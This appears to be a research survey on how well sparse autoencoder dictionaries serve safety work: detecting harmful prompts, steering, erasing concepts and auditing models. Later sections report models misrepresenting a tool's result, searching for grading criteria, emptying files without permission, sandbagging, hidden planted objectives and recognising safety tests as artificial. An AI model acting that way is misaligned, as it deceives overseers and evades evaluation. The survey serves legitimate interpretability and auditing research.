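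The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. In both sets, the researchers added jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) to some of the harmful prompts. They made other prompts harmless by asking only for a trivial operation on the text, such as counting its words. The jailbreaks and trivial operations in the unfamiliar set were different from those in the training set.

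The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and at least 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A sparse probe on about 20 latents fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar set. The researchers had expected the sparse probe to do better there.

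Part of the problem was that the dictionary had discarded information. On familiar prompts, a dense probe on the reconstructions had an AUROC only 0.002 lower than one on the activations, but on unfamiliar prompts the gap was 0.048. The probe on reconstructions ranked about 5% of pairs of unfamiliar prompts wrongly, compared with at most 0.1% for the probe on activations. A team that ran the four-detector comparison only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstructions had kept everything relevant.

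Google trained its original dictionaries for the chat model on web text rather than conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap between the latents and the dense probe, and training new dictionaries on chat data alone did no better. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. This is some evidence that the concept's rarity in the training data was not the main problem, although the researchers suspected their measurements were noisy.

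The average interpretability score predicted these results poorly. When the researchers reset some latents to random values before fine-tuning, the score could fall below that of the original chat dictionary, but the probes still improved.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the dictionary, because its latents had helped improve the dense probe. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, which worked because only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. The researchers then removed such formatting differences from the data, which kept the dense probe from learning them.

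### What the gap means

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would need many latents to detect it. It may also be a vague category that depends on the labellers' values, though it would then be surprising that dense probes transferred so well. The relevant concepts may be simple, but the dictionary may have learned them badly or missed some. Latents may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not favour the relevant ones. The researchers guess that several of these explanations are true.

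Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed that the experiment tests dictionaries at all. He thinks sparse probes might transfer no better than dense ones even if a dictionary decomposed the activations perfectly. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He would consider the test fairer if a person read the latents and chose which ones the probe may use.

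One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implies that the dictionary failed to find the right concepts, whatever the reason. Another commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse, because that would not depend on a human definition of harm.

This dispute matters little to a monitoring team, since the dense probe is the better detector on either account. It matters more to someone deciding whether to invest in a better dictionary, because if Marks is right, even a much better dictionary might not match the probe.

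### Probing in difficult conditions

Harmful intent is only one concept, and dictionaries might do better on others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from identifying whether a text mentions a living room to identifying whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The sparse probes used 16 or 128 dictionary latents. The other probes were trained on the original activations and included logistic regression (a standard dense probe) and small neural networks.

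"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested whether adding sparse probes helps someone who already has the other methods. For each dataset, the study picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with sparse probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen because a method may do best on validation data by luck.

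They then made the tasks harder in ways that resemble work on rare safety concepts. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and mislabeled up to half of the examples. Sparse probes should have had their best chance of helping here, since dense probes need more data to find the right direction. On average, sparse probes gave no meaningful benefit in any of these conditions.

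Dense probes also did better when the test data differed in kind from the training data. In one case, the probes were trained on English texts and tested on French ones. A latent for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, and it was not active on the French translation of the phrase. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant from the sparse probe raised its AUROC on this task by only 0.024, so accidental patterns were not the main reason for the failure.

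An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for dictionaries in detecting biology-related misuse. Its probes used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, instead of its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, sparse probes beat the alternatives on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. But those alternatives still used only the last token. Adding a dense probe that could also combine information from the whole prompt lowered the share to 8.7%.

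Whether a better summary score predicted better results on these tasks depended on what had improved the score. Dictionaries with a higher L0, which generally reconstruct activations better, also gave better sparse probes. The number of latents made little difference. Across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, the newer ones seemed to give slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels conclude that the newer designs' better reconstruction had not improved probing.

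One reader of the post doubted that even an ideal dictionary would pass this test, because the study used the same layer for every task and the model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. When a concept is unclear at the chosen layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related features, which a probe on 16 latents cannot do. One of the researchers agreed that this somewhat favoured dense probes but did not expect it to change the results much.

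The training method in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, described earlier as a remedy for absorption, also improved sparse probes on unfamiliar data. Explained variance stayed about the same for Gemma and fell slightly for Pythia, so someone choosing a Pythia dictionary by explained variance would have rejected the one with better probes. Dense probes on the original activations still did better than the sparse probes from either dictionary.

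### When dense probes fail too

Dense probes do not always transfer well. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether a model's activations show that a question can be answered from the information given. They chose this concept because it takes different forms in different settings. A question about a passage may ask for a fact the passage omits, while an equation may contain a variable whose value is unknown.

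They used dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and chose latents using 2,000 questions about passages. On new questions of the same kind, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and dense probes about 90%. On four other datasets, the results were mixed for both:

- Both did well on equations.
- A few of the chosen latents matched the dense probe on another set of questions about passages.
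- The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions.
- On questions about celebrities' ages, which the model can answer only if it recognises the name, some latents did considerably better than the dense probe, which did badly.

These results are for layer 31, and most were worse at layer 20. Layer 20 did contain good latents for three of the datasets, but the search on passages had not found them. The dictionary therefore contained the concept in several forms, and searching with examples from one domain found the latents for that domain. Combining several of the chosen latents improved accuracy on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones. The study did not compare dictionaries with different summary scores, but its results varied so much within a single dictionary that one average could hardly have predicted them.

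This means a safety team should include examples from every important domain in the data it uses to choose latents, as well as in the test set. Otherwise, it may miss the latents it needs.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar features. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, different combinations can produce activations that no straight boundary separates correctly. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees in a plane, suppose a probe for feature 1 is trained on inputs with features 1 and 2 (positives) and inputs with features 2 and 3 (negatives), all at equal strength. These two activations and the activation for features 1 and 3 form an equilateral triangle. A boundary halfway between the positives and the negatives passes through the third corner, so the probe cannot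 classify inputs with features 1 and 3.

SAEs also failed to recover the features in the paper's synthetic tests, but sparse coding succeeded. Sparse coding searches for the best latent strengths for each activation instead of computing them in one pass, as an SAE's encoder does. This suggests that the encoder may cause some of the failures, but the evidence so far comes from synthetic data.

### Two favourable cases

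Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the best-known practical success. Goodfire builds interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. For privacy reasons, the detectors had to be trained on synthetic messages but work on real ones. The main concern was that they would miss personal information.

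Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to label which tokens contained personal data. Some classifiers received the model's activations, and others received the strengths of a dictionary's 32,768 latents. On real messages, the classifier that used latents had higher recall than all the others, including activation-based ones that could combine information across tokens, and Rakuten put it into use. Using the model this way also worked far better than asking it to find personal data, with an F1 of 96% compared with 51%.

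Two details limit what this shows about dictionaries. A small language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the dictionary when detections had to cover exactly the right tokens, and did better when they only had to cover at least half of them. Also, the classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it could use all the latents, so its success doesn't show that any single latent detects addresses reliably.

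Goodfire was surprised by the result and suggests several reasons it differs from earlier results. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in other studies, the dictionary had fewer latents relative to the size of the activation, and the task was to label tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. In a test on synthetic data, the dictionary lost its advantage when all the text was English. Because Goodfire mainly compared classifiers on one dictionary, the study provides no evidence about whether better summary scores would have helped.

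Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, report a different kind of benefit. They built monitors that label the topic of each token while a model is writing, which could reveal when a billing assistant starts giving legal advice. The monitors chose among seven topics, such as finance and healthcare, using 150 latents from each of the last ten layers of Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They were trained on 7,000 synthetic conversations but also worked on the models' own responses. With well-chosen latents, they assigned 90–98% of the response tokens to a topic the user had asked about.

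Monitors that used the activations directly were about as accurate as those that used the dictionary. But the monitors with a fixed set of latents were much smaller, with 1.4–3.6 million parameters for either model, compared with 7.6–20.7 million for those on the 4B model's activations.

The choice of latents had a large effect on performance. For one type of monitor on Gemma 3 4B, choosing the most active latents gave an average F1 of 87.4% on the synthetic test conversations, while choosing the latents whose strength differed most between topics gave 96.4%. On the model's own text, the same change raised the share of tokens assigned to a requested topic from 69% to 95%. Both versions used the same dictionaries, so explained variance, L0 and every other summary of those dictionaries were identical.

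Removing topics, changing their order or inserting off-topic remarks lowered the monitors' average F1 by at most 5 percentage points. The average obscured a larger drop in one monitor, where inserted remarks lowered precision for the "general news" topic from 84% to 61% while the other topics changed by only one or two points. All seven topics were common in the training data, so these results may not carry over to rare safety concepts.

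### How stable the readings are

A monitor should give the same reading when a user rewords a request without changing its meaning. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by replacing one word with a synonym in short texts. In dictionaries for three models, only 66–73% of the most active latents were still among the most active after the change.

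The individual latents tracked were more stable, and none switched on or off because of a synonym. But these were the latents with the highest or lowest activations on each text, so they were the least likely to change. A latent just above its threshold might well switch off. Some change in the full set is also reasonable, since synonyms differ in tone and usual context, and the model's own activations change with them.

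Changes chosen to disturb the dictionary had a much larger effect. Changing a single token could switch off most of the latents the researchers selected, including some with clear and consistent descriptions. But the concept could usually still be read from the model's activations. For concepts such as whether a prompt was harmful, these changes raised the miss rate of linear probes by at most 4.5 percentage points. The changes targeted the dictionary and not the probes, so this does not prove that a probe would withstand an attack aimed at it.

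Larger dictionaries were slightly less stable when words were replaced with synonyms. For Gemma 2 9B, 71.5% of the most active latents stayed the same with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, and 68.7% with one of 131,000. Larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better, so choosing by explained variance would not have favoured the more stable one. A team can run a similar check on its own latent by rewording each positive example several times and counting how often this changes whether the latent raises an alarm. Anyone who reads the full list of active latents to understand a response should expect part of it to depend on the exact wording.

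### Removing a concept

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. These tests later became the SCR and TPP scores in SAEBench.

In one test, they trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore rely on gender. They then set latents related to gender to zero and measured accuracy on biographies with every combination of gender and profession. The score is

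(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

Suppose the biased classifier is right 65% of the time, an unbiased one 95%, and the edited one 80%. The edit recovers 15 of the 30 percentage points of accuracy lost to the bias, so the score is 0.5.

TPP also measures side effects, because it subtracts the damage to the other classes' probes from the damage to the intended class's probe. If accuracy falls by 30 percentage points for the intended class and 5 for each of the others, the score is 25 points. Deleting half the dictionary would damage every probe, so it would not score well.

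TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, which reconstruct better at a given sparsity than the older ReLU design, also did better on both tests. L0 was a less useful guide to performance. For Gemma 2 2B, the bias test favoured an L0 between 20 and 100, but the best L0 for TPP was quite different, so a dictionary chosen for one kind of erasure may be a poor choice for another. Chanin later found that these scores can fall as a dictionary improves, which is another reason not to rely on them for ranking dictionaries.

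Marks, who helped to develop the original version, acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well on the gender task. He still sees a use for the method where nobody can collect labelled examples that separate the unwanted concept from the intended one. A person could then recognise the unwanted latents by reading what they respond to.

### Detection and steering compared

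Steering means pushing a model towards a concept while it writes, usually by adding a direction to its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same concepts, so its results show how closely the two abilities are related. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For steering, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a response that includes the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction scores 0.

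| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent whose description matches the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best separates labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

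The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but the worst in the table at steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score. The AUROC of 0.695 is also a reason to be cautious about descriptions, because the concepts came from published descriptions of these same latents. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the descriptions, which often concern particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

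A direction that detects a concept perfectly can still be a poor way to steer. Suppose activations have two dimensions. The concept adds (1, 0) when present, and an unrelated feature adds n × (1, 1), where n varies from input to input. A detector with direction (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, whatever the value of n. But adding (1, −1) to the activation is the same as adding the concept twice and removing one unit of the unrelated feature, since 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). The second entry, which cancels the unrelated feature in detection, therefore causes a side effect in steering.

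An SAE can avoid this problem because it detects with the encoder and steers with the decoder direction. Steering still works only if the decoder direction is right and the model uses it in producing its output. A latent may respond to a concept in the text but have little influence on what the model writes next.

Explained variance has no direct role in this kind of steering. The usual procedure sets one latent's strength to a chosen value, rebuilds the activation, and adds back the original reconstruction error. If x is the original activation, z the latent's original strength, α the new strength and d its decoder direction, everything else cancels and the result is

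edited activation = x + (α − z)d

The effect of editing a feature depends on its decoder direction and how much its strength changes. The edit leaves in place whatever the rest of the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Later work mostly attributes the poor result in *AxBench* to the choice of latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a concept in the input from latents that influence the output. It estimates which tokens each decoder direction would make more likely, then measures how well those tokens match the text on which the latent is active (the input score) and the actual change in the model's writing (the output score). Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

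Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained better results with the same family of dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents whose activity matched the tags. They filtered the matches by output score, kept the best 50 for each site, and chose a steering strength for each latent. Prompting still did better, but on several sites the latents did about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, had done in *AxBench*.

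Their method favours the dictionary because it starts with many possible topics and keeps those for which the dictionary has a good latent. A safety team usually starts with one concept and has to accept whatever latents exist for it. The study shows that some latents steer well, but not whether a dictionary will have a good one for refusing harmful requests.

Leaving out the output score made steering only modestly worse, so the labelled posts alone were enough to identify many latents with the right effect. In *AxBench*, by contrast, choosing latents with labels did not improve steering. The different concepts and the separate steering strengths may explain some of the difference. Dictionaries with low and high L0 steered about equally well.

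A single latent may also be too little to steer a model well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing only the latents with the best statistical scores is consistently suboptimal. When a dictionary splits a concept among several latents, some lower-ranked ones steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. The paper recommends adding these latents, which can be found by comparing their directions with that of a linear probe.

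### Measuring side effects

An edit can have the intended effect and still do more harm than good. In *AxBench*, stronger steering with every method consistently made the models worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

Suppose an edit makes a model refuse 98% of harmful requests instead of 80%, but also makes it refuse 15% of harmless requests instead of 2%. On a service that receives a million requests a day, one in a thousand of them harmful, the model would refuse 180 more harmful requests and about 130,000 more harmless ones each day. A test on harmful requests alone would show the large improvement but miss the added refusals of harmless requests.

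*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures instability, where the same edit pushes the output in different directions in different contexts, and collateral spread, which is how many other latents the edit changes and by how much. Both were partly predictable before any edit, using statistics about the latent that take little compute. But the statistics that worked depended on the model and the dictionary, so a rule learned on one dictionary may fail on another.

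A team can use such statistics to discard unpromising latents, but it still has to test the edit on harmful and harmless requests across a range of topics, and on ordinary tasks unrelated to the concept. It needs to run these tests at the steering strength it intends to use, because a latent that causes no problems at a low strength may disrupt the model at a higher one.

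## Searching for concepts nobody has named in advance

Auditors can't collect labelled examples of a problem that nobody suspects. To find a hidden preference or an unexpected habit, they therefore need a list of possibilities to search, and a dictionary provides one. Dictionaries do relatively better at this than at detection and steering, where simpler methods usually work better. An auditor can check any problem that a latent reveals, but if the search finds nothing, the dictionary may just lack the right latent.

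### The argument for discovery

Peng and colleagues try to reconcile the poor results on detection and steering with successes elsewhere. Their argument has four steps:

1. The poor results come from tasks where someone names a concept and then acts on it, by detecting it, steering towards it or removing it. Many other methods can do this.
2. The successes come from tasks where the concept is the answer, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.
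3. These tasks need a list of candidates that is short enough to search and varied enough to contain the answer. Dictionaries supply such a list, and probes and prompts are less suited to producing one.
4. Once the search has suggested a concept, people can label the data for it directly and no longer need the latent. They can therefore catch a latent's errors at this stage, whereas in detection or steering the errors do direct harm.

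A concept counts as unknown here if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept is familiar. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing whether it makes headlines more popular.

The main evidence is a 2025 study of headlines by Movva and colleagues. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the texts, picked the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic modelling or prompting a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model writes a rhyming couplet. When the model finished a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was already active, and the next line ended with that word. This suggested that the model plans its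 rhymes in advance, which they confirmed by changing its internal states.

These studies show that a dictionary can find something useful, but a safety auditor may need to find one particular thing. Movva and colleagues could succeed with any handful of good hypotheses. They also trained their SAE on the kind of text they were studying, so the concepts that mattered were probably fairly common in its training data. An auditor often has a dictionary trained on general text, where a rare problem may not appear often enough to get a latent. Movva is one of the position paper's two lead authors, so more evidence from other groups would help.

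The fourth step works only if people can label the concept. It is easy to judge whether a headline expresses surprise, but much harder to judge whether a model is hiding what it can do.

Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers will consider known concepts more important, and that dictionaries may yet prove useful for known concepts too. Neither point affects their claim about discovering unknown ones.

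### What a clean search is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain hidden problem. Let s be the probability that the search would find the problem if it were there, and suppose that follow-up tests eliminate every false lead. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the problem exists becomes

0.2 × (1 − s) / (1 − 0.2 × s)

With s at 90%, this probability is 2.4%, so the clean result is reassuring. It is 11% with s at 50%, and 18% with s at 10%, barely lower than before the search. If the search finds the problem and other tests confirm it, the value of s no longer matters.

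A dictionary can therefore support a claim to have found a problem much better than a claim that there is none. To make the second claim, an auditor has to know s, but explained variance, L0 and interpretability scores do not measure it. Templeton and colleagues called their set of latents for Claude 3 Sonnet incomplete. Even a high average s would not rule out a particular problem, because s is close to zero for a problem that affects no latent the auditor would notice.

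### Finding flaws in datasets

Dictionaries have also helped people find accidental patterns in labelled data. For example, Smith and colleagues found that only their harmless prompts contained question marks. They noticed this by taking the latents that differed most between harmful and harmless prompts and reading what those latents responded to. They doubted that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

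The finding was easy to confirm by counting question marks. The dictionary doesn't have to belong to the model the team wants to monitor, because the flaw is in the data. A team could look for such patterns with a small public model and its dictionary before training a probe on a larger model.

Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results without a dictionary. They ran a linear probe over a large body of general text and read the passages with the highest scores. If most of these passages are questions, for example, the probe has probably learned to detect questions. A probe that relies on several patterns at once might be harder to interpret this way, because the strongest pattern could dominate the top passages. A dictionary may list the patterns separately. Smith and colleagues thought the simpler method would probably have worked for them too.

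### Audits of released models

Anthropic has used dictionaries in several pre-release audits of its own models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals. Researchers trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model, a copy saved partway through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts and listed the latents whose average strength had changed most.

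Several latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had increased most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the latents only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not explain the increase. The top-ten lists also included latents for features such as colons in structured data, so someone had to judge which entries mattered.

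The researchers concluded that the model had become more inclined to treat these scenarios as artificial. Other evidence supported this: the model was also saying more often that it was being tested, and when the researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved more in some evaluations, though no more than earlier Claude models did. The latents therefore pointed to a weakness in the safety tests, which may have made the model look better than it was.

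No latents for deception or secrecy appeared on the lists, but Anthropic warns that this "absence of evidence does not conclusively rule this hypothesis out". The method could have missed these concepts for two reasons. First, the ranking used averages over tokens. A latent that rises from 0 to 20 on one token in 10,000 raises its average by only 0.002, so it would rank below a latent that rises by 0.01 on every token. Second, Anthropic checked that the dictionary worked on other snapshots by confirming that reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable. A concept that emerged later in training, on a small share of tokens, would hardly affect either number.

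Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the same kind of comparison, with the same check on the dictionary, found no particularly concerning patterns. It also describes a case that turned out to be more complicated than the active latents suggested. A software tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Latents for deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model intended to deceive the user.

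The researchers used an attribution graph, which traces how latents influence one another and the output. It indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used that result in its answer. They found no sign that an intention to deceive had produced the answer. But latents for deception and mistakes were also active after the model answered, and two other methods suggested that the model then recognised its report as false. The latents gave the researchers good reason to investigate, but reading them alone would have been misleading about what caused the answer.

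Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a search that combined known and unknown concepts. Researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), and added others they had noticed during earlier investigations. They then sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which one of these latents was stronger than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as fiction about deceitful characters. People then read the most worrying of the rest.

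In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched its file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, a latent for guilt was active while the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead. Nobody knew about these behaviours in advance, although the concepts were already known. People could confirm both behaviours by reading the transcripts. The examples do not show how many similar episodes activated none of the chosen latents.

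By June 2026, other methods had taken over much of this work. In the audit described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used trained probes to monitor for concerns named in advance, which fits the view that probes are better for known concepts. For open-ended investigation, it mainly used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short text descriptions. Anthropic cautions that these descriptions can contain invented details. Auditors now have alternatives to dictionaries for discovery as well, and should ask what a dictionary adds to them.

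### The hidden-objective audit

Researchers can test an audit by hiding a problem in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as an objective and to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) lists behavioural tests, data analysis and SAE tools among the methods used in such audits.

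The result shows that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but the number of successful teams doesn't measure how much the dictionary helped. Measuring that would require comparing teams that differed only in whether they had the dictionary. The sample is also so small that, if each team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be compatible with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the test, because they now know what the objective was.

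In a later exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. They did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers tried a public dictionary on two of the sandbagging models. They found latents that an auditor might have taken as weak evidence of deliberate errors, but remained "largely divided" on whether the dictionary would have helped. They already knew which models were sandbagging, which makes relevant latents much easier to recognise.

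### Measuring how much an audit misses

To estimate an audit's miss rate, a team can plant many different behaviours in copies of a model. It then gives some auditors the dictionary and others the same tools without it, and counts how many behaviours each group finds. It should include some unaltered copies, to measure false leads, and record whether each relevant latent was among those the auditors saw. Suppose the auditors with the dictionary get these results on 20 planted behaviours:

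| | Relevant latent shown | No relevant latent shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors found the behaviour | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Auditors missed it | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The miss rate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. In four of the nine misses, the dictionary provided a clue that the auditors did not use, so a better dictionary might not have helped. If auditors found eight behaviours without the dictionary, using it led to a net gain of three. With only 20 behaviours, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 68%.

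Sheshadri and colleagues ran a large test of this kind with AI auditors. They took Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and planted 14 behaviours in it, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models in two ways not to confess, which gave 56 models. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe.

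The dictionary tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, took the 50 strongest latents on each token, and kept only the tokens whose latents shared a theme. It provided little benefit on any of the four types of model. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had another model write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%.

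The dictionary did help in one highlighted case, a model trained to be sceptical about AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government had prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. A gap this large in the dictionary's favour would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons. But the researchers picked this case from many, so it is weaker evidence than if they had tested only this one. Three other tools did better than the dictionary, with 14 or 15 successes.

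Some failures came from the auditing agent. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The dictionary showed latents for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Other failures probably came from the prompts. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and neither the dictionary nor any other tool that used the model's internals helped find this. General prompts are unlikely to trigger this behaviour, and a latent cannot reveal a concept that is absent from the activations.

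An additional tool can also distract an auditor. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program, it found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the transcripts. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them. A team testing a dictionary should therefore compare results for each behaviour, because a small overall benefit could conceal losses on some of them.

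Repeated runs on the same behaviours are no substitute for testing an auditor on more of them. Even if an auditor found all 14, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 19% of behaviours like these. As with labelled examples, lowering that bound below 5% would take 59 different behaviours without a miss.

### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their models were trained narrowly on one explicit behaviour. Earlier research found that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. A behaviour that develops gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely and leave a less clear trace.

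The agent's success also depends on how the behaviour was planted. Half of the models learned from 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, and the others from conversations that demonstrated it. Documents about a model's hostility to regulation would presumably strengthen the model's association with the concept of regulation, and a dictionary may well have a latent for that concept. Across all tools, the agent missed 49% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It missed 78% in the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing.

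People also plant behaviours they can describe in a sentence, so a matching latent is more likely to exist and auditors are more likely to recognise it. Auditors in these tests usually know there is something to find, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

Planted behaviours may, however, be harder to find than natural ones if the model was trained to conceal them. A dictionary trained on the original model may also lack latents for concepts that the planting introduced. The miss rate is probably still higher for natural problems than for planted ones, but nobody has measured by how much.

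## A worked verdict on one dictionary

Consider an invented dictionary for an invented chat assistant, with made-up scores throughout. The company that runs the assistant wants to use the dictionary for safety work. Its developer publishes four figures:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | 85% |
| L0 | 80 |
| Mean maximum cosine similarity to a second training run | 0.82 |
| Coverage score over 20 concepts | 0.80 |

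These figures look respectable, but the first three do not show which concepts the dictionary covers. The similarity between runs is also hard to interpret. A mean of 0.82 could come from 75% of latents at 0.98 and 25% at 0.34, which would leave a quarter of the dictionary without a good counterpart in the other run.

### The concepts behind the average

The company asks for the results per concept. The best latent has an F1 of 0.92 for each of 17 concepts, such as French text and computer code, and 0.12 for each of the other three:

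(17 × 0.92 + 3 × 0.12) / 20 = 0.80

The company needs exactly those three: requests for help making a toxin, requests for help manipulating another person, and harmful plans that a user splits across several innocent-looking messages.

Each concept has a test set of 300 positives and 5,700 negatives, separate from the data used to choose the latents. A detector that is always active would have an F1 of 0.095, so an F1 of 0.12 is nearly worthless.

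To find out what went wrong, the company compares the four detectors described earlier, again by F1:

| Detector | Toxin requests | Manipulation | Split plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense probe on activations | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Dense probe on reconstructions | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Sparse probe on five latents | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Best latent | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The dictionary's reconstruction loses most of the information about toxin requests, so adding more latents to the detector would not help much. The company should use the dense probe on activations. If it also wants a latent, for example to edit the model, it can fine-tune the dictionary on text with many varied toxin requests and repeat the test.

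Information about manipulation survives reconstruction but is spread over many latents. The next step is to use Klotz and colleagues' matching method to look for a group of latents, or to look for a rule that combines them. *GateWatch* (2026) builds such rules by combining latents from several layers and tokens with human-readable Boolean logic. Such a rule could help a reviewer understand an alarm, but it would have to score above 0.93 to replace the dense probe.

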